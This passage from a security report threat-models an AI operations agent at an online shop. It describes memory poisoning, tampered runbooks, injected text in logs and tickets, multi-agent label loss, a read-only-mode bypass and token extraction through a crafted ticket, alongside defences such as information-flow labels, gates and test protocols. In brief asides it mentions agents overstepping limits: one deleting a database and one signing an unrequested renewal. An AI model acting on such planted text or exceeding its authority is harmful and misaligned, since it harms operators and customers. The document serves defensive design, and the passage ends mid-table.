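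A planted memory can also multiply, because an agent that acts on it saves a record of what it did, and that record may contain the attacker's idea. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems and suggest that several matching memories can make a malicious instruction look like an established practice.

The attack was weaker when the agent's memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, because more records competed for retrieval. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks, but with Memora, 45% of runs still had at least one affected task. The 45% figure matters more for the shop, because one wrong rollback is enough to cause harm.

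*MemPoison* (2026) reports that planted memories changed the answers of ten undefended agents 55% to 67% of the time. Memories from tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user, which matters because an operations agent gets most of its information from tools. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), attacks on an agent's actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request was close to the planted memory's subject, and in at most 5% otherwise. A false memory about checkout would therefore tend to go unnoticed until checkout fails again. These rates are more useful than older claims of over 95% success in planting a memory, which *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* traces to idealised settings.

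The shop's agent could also save a false fix without any attacker. If it records a restart as the cure as soon as response times recover, that record will remain when the fault returns. Requiring the agent to wait until the fault has been gone for a day, and then to save the fix only as a draft that an engineer has to approve, would prevent this.

Bilal and colleagues go further and advise against persistent memory by default, mainly because stored data can leak. Going without it also removes the risk of memory poisoning, but the agent then has to investigate every recurring fault from scratch. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that this trade-off is general, because saving and retrieving more makes agents better at long tasks but easier to poison. AM-Sentry, the defence proposed in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, is a compromise. It restricts what the agent may save,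 based partly on where the information came from, and screens each memory again when the agent retrieves it. At the shop, such a policy could let the agent save deployment records but not a customer's theory.

### How much of this evidence concerns runbooks?

None of these experiments attacked a company's real runbook collection. *PoisonedRAG* and the jamming study used factual questions about Wikipedia and web pages. *MemoryDojo* used office, travel, banking and chat tasks. *Poisoned Playbooks* is closer because its agent acts on documents that describe technical procedures, but that agent was looking for security flaws rather than repairing a service. Zambare and colleagues tested an operations agent, but they tampered with a history file rather than runbooks.

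The mechanism should carry over to runbook search, which uses the same kind of retrieval, but the percentages should not. A runbook collection is much smaller, outsiders can rarely add to it directly, and an operations agent can check many claims against a live system. These differences favour the defender. But a small collection may hold only one document on a given fault, so a single bad edit would leave the agent with no other document to compare it with.

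### What each defence catches at the checkout

Bilal and colleagues recommend several controls for stored documents. A second person reviews and approves each change. Signing adds a cryptographic mark to the approved text, so software can detect any later edit. The agent's software must check the mark against the passage it retrieves, because an attacker who can alter the index doesn't need to touch the original page. Filters can restrict the agent to documents with a known owner and a recent date. The agent also cites the passage behind each recommendation. A fallback gives it another way to continue when retrieval fails or the model keeps refusing.

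The table applies these controls to six problems at the shop. The verdicts follow from how each control works and not from measurements.

| Problem | Review and signing | Owner filter | Age filter | Citation | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor adds an unapproved page recommending a vulnerable version | Catches it | Catches it, if only the checkout team's pages count | Misses it, the page is new | The engineer may notice an unfamiliar page | Does not start |
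| A hurried colleague approves the contractor's bad edit to the runbook | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Helps if the engineer reads the passage critically | Does not start |
| An approved postmortem quotes a customer's theory | Misses it, the quotation is accurate | Misses it | Misses it while the postmortem is recent | Catches it, if the citation names the customer | Does not start |
| Someone adds an unapproved blocker page | Catches it | Catches it, if only the checkout team's pages count | Misses it | Has no answer to cite | Limits the delay |
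| The agent saves a false fix in its memory | Catches it, if the rule covers memory | Catches it, if the agent cannot own documents | Misses it | Shows that the fix comes from the agent's own notes | Does not start |
| The runbook still says to raise the limit to 300 | Misses it, the approval was genuine | Misses it | Catches it, if the date is that of the last check | The engineer may remember that other services now share the database | Does not start |

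Review and signing work best against outsiders and careless additions. They don't guarantee that a page is correct, and a reviewer with 20 edits to approve may not read them all. If a bad edit gets through, signing still lets investigators identify who approved it and which version the agent used.

An age filter should use the date when someone last tried the procedure. If it uses the date of the last edit, correcting a spelling mistake makes an outdated runbook look fresh. The filter should label old pages rather than hide them, because runbooks for rare faults are naturally old and may be the only help available. A rule that prefers the newest page would also favour a page that an attacker has just written.

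A citation shows the engineer where a recommendation comes from, but the cited runbook may itself be false. Comparing several documents is better if they are independent. Park and colleagues found that retrieving more sources substantially reduced the acceptance of false claims when correct documents existed, but failed when there were none. At the shop, the runbook, the postmortem and the agent's memory might all repeat one customer's theory, in which case the agent should count them as one source.

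The same team told the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not. In five cases that depended on the behaviour of running software, acceptance of the false claim fell from 100% to about zero. The instruction is easy to add, and the shop should use it. But in these cases the agents could use source code as evidence instead. Without such evidence, the instruction can make an agent cautious but can't supply the right answer. The researchers expect attackers to adapt, for example by presenting a false claim as a comment in the code, but they didn't test this.

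To limit jamming, the shop could allow the agent two refusals per incident. After that, the agent would drop the retrieved passages and open the signed checkout runbook by its fixed name. If it still refused, it would hand over to the engineer. The fallback copy needs the same protection as the main one. Otherwise an attacker could plant a blocker to push the agent towards an old, unsigned copy.

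The outdated step written in good faith is the hardest problem in the table, because nobody did anything suspicious. The best remedy is to write down the condition that made the advice safe. Before the step that raises the limit, the runbook should state that checkout must be the database's only user. An ordinary program can check this condition against the list of services connected to the database, find stock and delivery there, and block the step. The check works equally well if a contractor inserted the advice on purpose, provided the contractor can't also delete the condition. The shop should therefore store such conditions with the write tool that changes the limit, where people who can edit the wiki can't change them.

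## Where the trust boundaries lie and what may cross them

The shop's other checks also need protection from the people and programs they limit. Bilal and colleagues divide such a system into four zones:

| Zone | What belongs in it | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs | Tickets, outside documents, chat, log lines that users influence | The ticket queue, voucher codes in error messages |
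| Partly trusted stores | Internal runbooks, postmortems, records of normal behaviour | The checkout runbook, last year's postmortem |
| Privileged tools | Tools that change a system, including ticketing actions | Restart, rollback, configuration edits |
| Verification and governance | Policy rules, validators, simulators, approvals, protected audit logs | The gate, the engineer's approval, the change record |

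Their one design requirement is that the model can't bypass the last zone. The model doesn't belong to any zone. It reads from the first two and sends requests to the third, so its output deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy thing it has read.

### The checkout system as a diagram in words

A data-flow diagram shows people, programs and stores as boxes, with an arrow wherever data moves. At the shop, customers' browsers send orders to the checkout service and error reports to a collector. Checkout writes to the shared database and the log store. The ticket queue holds text written by customers, and the wiki holds text written by staff. The agent's software gathers material from all of these and sends it to a language model that another company hosts. The model returns a query or a proposed change. Queries go to read-only tools, while changes go to the gate, which refers them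 to the on-call engineer before instructing the deployment system.

Each of these arrows crosses a trust boundary:

| Crossing | What passes | Who controls the content | What the shop should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser to checkout | Orders, voucher codes, browser names | Any visitor | Length and format of each field |
| Browser to error collector | Error reports, order events | Anyone who copies the public key | Volume per sender, since nothing proves the reports true |
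| Customer to ticket queue | Symptoms, theories, requests | The customer, or whoever wrote the forwarded email | The author's name stays attached |
| Log store to agent | Error lines, traces | The service, and visitors in some fields | A filter replaces the visitors' words |
| Database to agent | Counts of connections and orders | The database, though customers can raise the counts | Agreement with other sources |
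| Wiki to agent | Runbooks, postmortems | Staff, contractors and anyone they quote | Signature, owner, date of the last test |
| Agent to the model's supplier | Everything the agent has gathered | All of the writers above | Software removes secrets first |
| Model to read-only tools | Queries | The model, and so possibly anyone it has read | The account can't write or reach unrelated data |
| Model to gate | A proposed change | The same | Policy, resulting state, evidence |
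| Engineer to gate | An approval | The engineer, who may have seen only the agent's summary | Identity, and a match with the exact change |
| Gate to live service | One approved change | The gate | A credential that allows only this change |
| Agent to tickets, postmortems and memory | Notes and drafts | The model | A label of origin, and a person who sends any reply |

### Why neither the model nor the network can be the boundary

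Some newer models resist planted text well, but test results don't show that an owner can rely on that resistance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with no defence around it, and none succeeded. They warn that this does not show immunity, because the attacks came from a fixed test set and adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model in a large trial. Zero successes in 949 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

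Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a better design rule. A model error or an injected instruction can make an agent do anything it could do at its user's request. The boundary therefore has to be ordinary software that allows or blocks an action regardless of what the model has concluded.

The network is also a poor boundary because text from outsiders can be stored inside it. The shop's log store is inside its private network and only staff can log in to it, but it holds whatever visitors typed into the voucher field. *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US standards agency NIST, rejects trust based on location alone. It covers who may connect to what, but the same caution should apply to text.

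A trust label should depend on who wrote the content, not on where it is stored. Microsoft and GitHub have added trust labels to GitHub's MCP server, which marks issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. Under this scheme, a customer's request would become trusted as soon as a bot copied it into a private repository.

### An artefact may suggest a change but never authorise it

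OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, advises them to prevent untrusted context from authorising consequential actions on its own. In IT operations, the rule should cover trusted artefacts too. A ticket, a log line or a signed runbook may give the agent a reason to propose a rollback, but permission has to come from the organisation's policy and, where the policy requires it, from an engineer who approves that particular rollback. A runbook's signature is not enough, because it shows only that someone once approved the procedure.

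Having a valid credential doesn't mean an agent has permission either. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. The shop's agent could make the same mistake by buying a larger database to fix a slow checkout.

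### Labels that travel with the data: FIDES

To apply the rule, the gate has to know where a proposal came from, even after the agent has summarised and combined its sources. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES at Microsoft to keep track of this. Every piece of data carries an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a list of people who may read it. When the agent combines x and y, the result gets the stricter label on both counts:

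- integrity(x, y) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted
- readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the shop's agent combines a customer's ticket, which the customer and staff may read, with the release record, which only staff may read. The result is labelled untrusted because of the ticket and staff-only because of the release record. Before every tool call, a policy program compares the data's labels with what the tool accepts. It would stop the agent from basing a rollback on this result or sending it to the customer.

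If an agent relies on these labels alone, reading one ticket makes the rest of the session untrusted, which is the problem Biba found disagreeable. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable, so the main model sees only a name such as ticket_7. To get information from the text, the main model queries a quarantined model, which has no tools, and it can restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. The label also records this restriction, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would refuse an untrusted sentence.

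The choice of question still matters. "Does the customer report that payment hangs?" is safe because a yes only starts an investigation, but "Is the new release to blame?" would let a stranger decide whether to roll it back.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions. Without policy checks, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o fell for 152 attacks. With the checks on, none succeeded against any design, but the agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking:

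| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES loses fewer tasks with a better model. It completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, and current models should do better. But it blocked some tasks by design. Many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how an operations agent uses a runbook. An organisation can label its wiki untrusted and require approval before the agent acts on a runbook, or label it trusted and let the agent act on a contractor's edits without approval.

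Costa and colleagues' zero also excludes attacks that changed only the agent's text, not its actions. Such attacks are important in operations. At the shop, for example, one could put a false diagnosis in the summary.

Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists FIDES's remaining weaknesses. The most serious is that data from any tool the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public, a default that an owner should reverse.

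### A plan made before reading: CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, a planning model receives only the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes the whole task as a short Python program. A special interpreter runs the program. Tool results go into variables hidden from the planning model, and a quarantined model extracts what the program needs from them. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that each value carries one tag for its sources and another for its permitted readers, and that a policy checks these tags at every tool call.

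At the shop, the program might fetch the latest releases and the database's connection count, then have the quarantined model sort the error messages into five possible causes. If the model picks "connections exhausted" and the count is rising, the program proposes a rollback. A visitor's planted sentence could make the model pick the wrong cause, but it couldn't add a step that installs software from the attacker's website. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the attacker's remaining influence "branch steering". It is still a problem for the shop because one branch ends in a rollback.

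The bigger difficulty is that investigations rarely follow a plan. The shop's agent chooses each query after seeing the last result, but CaMeL's planner has to choose its queries in advance. Planning ahead should work for a known fault with a good runbook, but less well for a new one.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects agents' success on 112 multi-step professional tasks, using five models. Putting CaMeL around each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5.

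### Where labels get lost

They also found that CaMeL protects a single agent but not a team of agents. In their demonstration, three agents each ran CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, an orchestrator (an agent that hands out subtasks) had them summarised, and a third was to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the data elsewhere. The first two agents safely handled this instruction as data. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and sent the email.

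The shop would have the same problem when its triage agent passes a ticket summary to the operations agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues solve it by splitting each handover into two channels. One carries the instruction and may not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data, with its labels attached, in variables that the receiving agent's planner can't read. In tests on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL around each agent, and 0% with the split channel. Splitting the channel lowered scores on the professional tasks by only a further 3.2 points.

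Labels also disappear in memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which memory systems merged old records and kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. A customer's guess that "the release may be at fault" could then return as an established fact. Storing a label of authority with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

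Summaries of a long session can also drop the user's own restrictions. In another test cited there, summaries kept only 17% of them on average. An engineer's instruction not to touch the database during the sale could be lost this way. The shop should store such instructions outside the conversation, where the gate can check them.

### How labels spread until they block everything

Strict labels also have the opposite fault, known as label creep. Each step that touches untrusted data produces more untrusted data, until the agent can hardly do anything. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without a language model, using 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each. They measured the share of calls that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one.

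Labels spread less when agents communicated directly than when messages passed through intermediaries. With five working agents and four restrictive calls per task, routing through a central orchestrator raised the share by about five percentage points over the ideal layout. Using more agents also reduced the spread but created more channels to watch. Five agents that can all talk to each other have 10 connections, and 20 agents have 190. Giving the restrictive calls to a few particular agents also helped, and the shop could do this by having only the triage agent read tickets. No layout stopped the spread completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove a label.

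As an alternative, *Sightline* (2026) tracks labels more precisely by estimating which inputs influenced a result and keeping only their labels. Under a policy like that of FIDES, it blocked all 34 attack calls, but that sample is too small to rule out a failure rate of several percent.

The usual alternative is to ask a person. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell that stores labels with files so that the labels survive a restart, completed 88.2% of its office-type tasks when someone could approve exceptions and 58.8% when it blocked every violation. Much of the usefulness of such systems therefore depends on the people who approve the exceptions.

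### The gate

Bilal and colleagues let the model propose a change but leave the decision to a separate program. In slightly simplified notation, their gate is

gate(a, E) = 1 if Policy(a) = 1 and Checks(x ⊕ a) = 1 and Integrity(E) = 1, otherwise 0

Here a is the proposed change, E the evidence the agent collected, x the system as it is now, and x ⊕ a the system after the change. All three tests must pass. For the resulting state, Bilal and colleagues suggest four example checks:

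- slow requests stay under a time limit with high probability
- the service keeps enough of its error budget, the amount of failure the owner tolerates in a period
- the change affects no more than a set number of users
- critical services can still reach each other

Suppose the release at 14:00 was version 42 of checkout and the one before it was 41. The shared database accepts 300 connections, of which stock and delivery may use 80 each and checkout 100. Two proposals reach the gate:

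| Test | Roll back checkout to version 41 | Raise checkout's connection limit to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Passes: 41 is an approved version, and the engineer has approved this rollback | Passes: the agent may propose it, and the engineer has approved it |
| Resulting state | Passes: 41 met the time limit yesterday and can read orders that 42 saved | Fails: the three services could open 460 connections, and the database accepts 300 |
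| Evidence | Passes: the release record and the database's own count agree | Fails: browser reports show a rush of orders, but the database doesn't |
| Result | Runs | Blocked |

The engineer approved both changes, so approval alone would have let the harmful one through. One failed test would have blocked it. The database's capacity would have stopped it even if someone had forged every order count.

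### A harmful change that passes every test

A month later, the shop releases version 43, which works properly and fixes a flaw that let customers read each other's addresses. The developers recorded the change as a routine bug fix, so nobody marked version 41 as unsafe.

A thief who has been exploiting a security hole in an online shop notices that the latest release has closed it. Just after the release, the thief opens hundreds of shopping baskets, each of which holds a database connection for as long as the shop allows. Response times and the number of open connections rise. The agent sees that checkout is slow and that there was a recent release, so it proposes rolling back to version 41, which would reopen the hole.

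The policy permits the rollback because version 41 is approved and the engineer agrees. The resulting state passes because version 41 ran well for weeks. The evidence passes because every measurement is true, and the filters find nothing to block because the thief hasn't planted any text. After the rollback, the thief stops, response times recover, and the postmortem attributes the slowdown to version 43.

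Bilal and colleagues also propose a risk score that a gate can compare with a limit:

Risk = α × reach + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

The owner sets the weights α, β and γ, but that wouldn't help here, because the rollback affects one service, the shop has done many like it, and its tests cover version 41 well. As Bilal and colleagues acknowledge, a gate is only as good as the policy, checks and evidence tests inside it. The shop could close this gap by having developers record which fixes a rollback would undo, but the gate still could not detect that the diagnosis was false.

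### Trial rollout and rollback

The shop can test the diagnosis with a trial rollout. It puts the old version, 41, on one of its ten checkout servers and sends that server a random tenth of the customers. If version 43 were leaking connections, the other nine servers would fill up while this one held steady. The thief's baskets fill all ten at about the same rate, so the release is not the cause.

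The trial must compare response times between servers at the same time. Comparing them before and after the rollback would have supported the wrong diagnosis, because the thief stopped. The trial also reopens the security hole for a tenth of the customers, so it should be short.

The system must be safe throughout the rollout as well as at the end, which Bilal and colleagues write as

Checks(x_t) = 1 for every time t from 0 to T

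When one server runs version 41 and nine run version 43, both versions save orders in the same database, so each must be able to read what the other has written. They also want the owner to decide in advance which measurement triggers a rollback and how fast it must happen. At the shop, the deployment system could restore the previous state without asking the agent if more than 2% of payments fail within five minutes.

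### Narrow tools and short-lived credentials

Limits on each tool reduce the number of bad proposals that the gate has to catch. The rollback tool should accept a service name and an approved version, not an arbitrary command. Developers can't assume that their agent framework enforces such limits. An audit cited in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that three agent frameworks all controlled which tools an agent could use, but none by default checked the values the agent passed to those tools.

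A tool's read-only mode may not prevent writes. TrendAI's *Agentic AI's Shadow Pipeline* describes a widely used MCP server for PostgreSQL databases whose read-only mode an agent could bypass. TrendAI also used a crafted support ticket to get an agent to extract login tokens and post them in a public comment. The IT team should make the database account itself read-only, so that writes stay blocked even if the tool is faulty. OpenAI's guide more generally advises putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

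OpenAI recommends issuing a token for each task and exchanging it for a short-lived credential limited to one resource and one kind of action. For the shop's rollback, the credential could be valid for five minutes and only allow restoring version 41 of checkout. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted a database with such a credential.

Even with short-lived credentials, an organisation needs one control to stop an agent and another to cancel its tokens. A token the agent has already passed on can still work after the agent stops, and work under way can continue after the token is cancelled. An agent that retries after a crash may also receive a fresh token for the same approval and repeat the change, so the gate should count how many times it has used each approval.

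### What a person's approval adds

Human approval can help because an engineer may know things that no rule contains, such as that version 43 fixed something important, but it is weak as a routine check. Bilal and colleagues name fatigue, excessive trust in automation, time pressure and unclear ownership as reasons it fails. Microsoft adds that constant requests make people less vigilant and remove the autonomy that made the agent useful.

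Reviewers can also have good reasons to approve and still be wrong. MAESTRO's *Worked Example*, a threat model of an invented company with three deployment agents, follows a malicious code change to production. Planted text leads the first agent to approve the code, the later agents rely on that approval, and the reviewer sees "Code Review: Approved, Staging: Healthy". The two messages look like separate confirmations, but neither shows whether the code is malicious. The example proposes limiting each reviewer to ten requests per hour and reviewing 15% of approved deployments a second time, but gives no evidence for either number.

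The better remedy is to send engineers fewer, more informative requests. The gate should automatically reject what it can, then show the engineer the exact change, the affected services, any failed or missing checks, and the author of each important claim. It should take this information from the records, not from the model's summary.

### What STRIDE, MAESTRO and OWASP's list find in the same diagram

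Teams often start a threat model from a published list. STRIDE is the oldest of the three compared here. MAESTRO, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model at the bottom to outside services and people at the top. Teams then look for attacks that cross several layers. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. The list includes goal hijacking, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and the exploitation of people's trust in agents.

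Applied to the shop's diagram, their categories catch different things:

| Problem at the shop | STRIDE | MAESTRO | OWASP's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket leads to a rollback through two agents | Elevation of privilege | Finds the whole chain | Privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents |
| Nobody can show who approved a change | Repudiation | Audit trail | No entry of its own |
| A visitor's sentence in an accurate log | Easy to miss, since nobody altered the log | Prompt injection, if the team counts logs as an input | Goal hijacking |
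| A tired engineer approves everything | No category | Approval fatigue | Exploitation of human trust |
| An outdated runbook, written in good faith | No category, since nobody attacked | Possible, since it allows for causes without an attacker | Fits poorly under memory poisoning |
| True measurements that suggest the wrong cause | No category | No category | No category |

STRIDE is most useful for going through the crossings one at a time, because its questions are simple and cover the ordinary software around the agent. It works poorly when the agent acts on an accurate record and uses permissions it really has. MAESTRO is better for that case, but its results depend on what the team includes in its diagram. None of the eight threats in its worked example involves an outsider who writes into telemetry, although the invented company has a monitoring platform. OWASP's list is a good reminder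 of what others have seen, but it doesn't show which of the shop's services share a database.

The shop could apply STRIDE to each crossing, trace two or three full chains as MAESTRO does, and then check OWASP's list for gaps. The shop itself has to add the question behind the last row by asking which true facts could lead the agent to make the wrong change.

### What official guidance asks for

OpenAI's guide also recommends STRIDE, along with two catalogues of attackers' methods, but advises companies to treat the agent as an actor in its own right and not just as another service. It includes a useful measure of risk, which is the worst result an agent can bring about before anyone or anything else makes an independent decision. If the shop's agent may restart checkout without approval, the worst result is a restart every minute until somebody notices, rather than a single restart, unless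 the gate limits the number.

A tool that only reads today may gain a write function in an update, so the guide recommends blocking the new function until its owner has reviewed it. It also recommends that companies practise stopping an agent before they give it more freedom.

US government guidance on agents is less developed. NIST and CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, run an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and CAISI has summarised the responses to its request for information on agent security. NIST's cybersecurity centre has a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents. None of these is a finished standard the shop could follow. Older principles, such as giving each program only the privileges it needs, remain the firmest official basis for its design.

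### Who should prevent these attacks?

Monitoring platforms, agent makers and operators disagree about who should act, and each has a reason to expect the others to do it. In GhostJacking, for example, a platform recorded hostile text, an operator had connected an agent to that platform, and the agent acted on the text.

The vendor of a monitoring platform can argue that the platform's job is to record what happened, including hostile requests, which engineers need to see as they were. The vendor doesn't know whether a person or an agent will read the log, and can't reliably tell a planted diagnosis from a real one. Sentry's reported refusal to make a deeper fix fits this view.

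Agent makers argue that only the customer knows what the agent is supposed to do. OpenAI's guide states that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. Under the guide, a provider that runs the agent on its own platform also has duties, such as securing the service, isolating customers from one another and protecting any credentials it stores. The customer still decides what the agent may access and when it needs approval.

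Operators can reply that they bought a product to investigate faults and connected it as instructed. They can't inspect the model and may not learn that a default setting lets agents recruit each other, as happened with ServiceNow.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in leaving responsibility with the owner of the deployment, but Bilal and colleagues, who don't sell agents, do the same. They make the owner responsible for the authority granted, the design of the gates, monitoring and recovery. It seems right that the owner makes the final decision, since nobody else knows that stock and delivery share checkout's database. But platforms and agent makers still have work that only they can do well. A platform may not know whether a text is malicious, but it often knows which field a stranger filled in and could pass that on as a label, as GitHub's server has begun to do in a cruder form. An agent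 maker can enforce such labels and treat unlabelled data as untrusted.

Better records won't settle who is to blame. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* separates finding the step that failed from deciding who is legally responsible. According to an analysis it cites, no rule for assigning responsibility meets four basic requirements at once when people and agents influence each other in a loop and their combined autonomy is high enough. The shop should therefore agree with its suppliers, before an incident, on who labels outside text, who must announce a new write function, and who pays if either task is not done.

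## A complete threat model for the checkout incident, and how to test it

The shop can now combine its attackers, artefacts, boundaries and assets in one table. A thief gains most from rolling checkout back to a version before 43, because those versions let customers read each other's addresses.

### Eight threats in one table

| Threat | Attacker | Artefact | Boundary crossed | Asset harmed | Countermeasure | Remaining risk | Test |
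|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False diagnosis | Web visitor | Voucher code in an error log | Log store to agent | Operational truth, then change integrity | A filter replaces visitors' words | A new release writes messages that the filter doesn't recognise | Put a harmless marker in every field before each release, then a false diagnosis |
| Rollback request | Ticket writer | Ticket and its summary | Customer to ticket queue, then triage agent to operations agent | Change integrity | The customer's name stays on the summary, and a customer's text can't justify a change | The ticket still suggests where to look first | File the same ticket as a customer and as an engineer |
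| False orders | Key holder | Order counts from browsers | Browser to error collector | Operational truth | Comparison with the database's own count | The attacker can cause a mismatch and so disable the write tools | Submit false orders during a real connection leak |
| Edited runbook | Document editor | Runbook | Wiki to agent | Change integrity | A second reviewer, a signature, and conditions stored with the write tool | A hurried reviewer approves the edit | Change one step and compare the agent's proposals |
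| Blocker page | Document editor | Wiki page | Wiki to agent | Workflow availability | After two refusals, the agent opens the signed runbook by name | A short delay | Add the page and time the diagnosis |
| False lesson | Nobody | The agent's memory | Agent to memory | Operational truth | Each lesson stays a draft until the fault has been gone for a day and an engineer approves it | The engineer approves a wrong draft | Restart checkout during a leak and see what the agent saves |
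| Changed tool | Supplier | Tool description or result | Supplier to agent | All three | Fixed tool versions, no outgoing network access by default, the gate | An approved tool returns false results | Replace the tool with an altered copy |
| Staged slowdown | Thief who opens hundreds of baskets | True measurements | Browser to checkout | Operational truth, then change integrity | A trial rollout on one server, and a list of the fixes that a rollback would undo | Developers leave a security fix off the list | Fill baskets just after a healthy release |

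The shop leaves two attackers out of its threat model and records why. Someone who controls a checkout server can read customers' data there without fooling the agent, so the shop handles that threat mainly through its ordinary server security. A hostile cloud provider could defeat every countermeasure in the table.

### Ranking the threats

The shop ranks threats first by damage, judged by reach and reversibility, and then orders those that do similar damage by how easily the attack works with the countermeasure in place. The damage depends on what the agent may do, so each threat gets three ranks, one for each kind of agent. A read-only agent reports, and an engineer makes any change by hand. A proposing agent needs an engineer to press Approve. An acting agent needs only to pass the gate's automatic checks.

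| Threat | Reach at worst | Reversibility | Ease | Read-only | Proposing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged slowdown | All customers' addresses | None, once stolen | Requires knowing about the hole, but no planted text | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| False diagnosis | All customers' addresses | None, once stolen | Anyone can try, but the filter must have a gap | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Rollback request | All customers' addresses | None, once stolen | Requires a free account and a lost author label | 7 | 4 | 3 |
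| Edited runbook | All customers' addresses | None, once stolen | Requires wiki access and a careless reviewer | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Changed tool | Whatever the agent sends to the tool, and decisions based on its results | None for a leak | Requires control of a supplier | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| False orders | Checkout, stock and delivery | Perhaps an hour | The key is public, but the database's count exposes the forgery | 8 | 6 | 6 |
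| False lesson | Later incidents of the same kind | Quick, once someone notices | Happens without an attacker | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Blocker page | Investigations of slow checkouts | Quick, once someone notices | Requires wiki access | 4 | 8 | 8 |

A read-only agent can't reopen the security hole, so the changed tool ranks first, because it receives whatever the agent sends it and nobody can undo a leak. The false lesson, the edited runbook and the blocker page come next because they affect every slow checkout until someone finds them. The other four threats each mislead only one investigation, and an engineer who repairs the fault by hand has a fair chance of noticing.

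Once the agent can propose changes, an engineer can reopen the hole with a single approval. The staged slowdown rises from fifth to first because an engineer who checks the charts will find them all consistent with the agent's account. The edited runbook is second because an engineer would probably check the proposal against that same page. A false diagnosis or a customer's request is easier to catch, provided the approval screen shows who wrote each important claim.

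Without the engineer, that chance is gone. The false diagnosis and the rollback request then rank above the edited runbook, because far more people can attempt them. False orders stay sixth at both stages, because the gate also checks the database's capacity before anyone can raise the connection limit.

These ranks are judgements about one shop, and a team with different data would order the threats differently. They still show that a team should test for the next stage before moving to it. If the shop looked only at its read-only ranking, it would treat the staged slowdown as a minor problem until it enabled the write tools.

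### Setting up the tests

Bilal and colleagues propose a four-step protocol for testing the security of operations agents. The shop could apply it like this:

1. **Fix the tools and the policy.** The team writes down the model, its instructions, each tool and the gate's rules, and changes none of them during the test.
2. **List the surfaces.** These are the places where each attacker in the table can write, such as the voucher field, the ticket form and the wiki.
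3. **Run clean and attacked versions side by side.** Both start with the same fault and the same traffic, and differ only in what the attacker adds.
4. **Report task and security outcomes together.** An agent that never does anything would otherwise get a perfect security score.

The first step should include only policies that software enforces. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of developers' instruction files for agents, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control. If the shop's only rule against old versions is a sentence in the agent's instructions, the test measures whether the model obeys that sentence, not whether the gate works.

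The shop should run each attack in two situations. In one, the new release is leaking connections, so the planted explanation competes with a true one. In the other, checkout is healthy and the attacker has only triggered an alert. The shop should also run each attack with the countermeasure switched off, because if the agent ignores the planted voucher text even without the filter, the test doesn't show whether the filter works.

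A failed attack counts as evidence only if the agent received it. *COPEX* (2026), a set of 125 attack scenarios for agents that use MCP, kept a scenario only when the record of a run showed the intended mechanism operating. The shop can make a similar check by searching the agent's context for the planted text.

Finally, every run has to start fresh. Deleting the last conversation may not be enough, because the server that runs the model can keep a working copy of earlier text. In tests cited in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, text left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text was no longer in the request.

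### What to measure

Suppose the shop runs 40 connection leaks without an attack and the same 40 with a false diagnosis in the voucher field. The filter is off, the write tools act on a test copy, and the results are invented:

| Measure | What it counts | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
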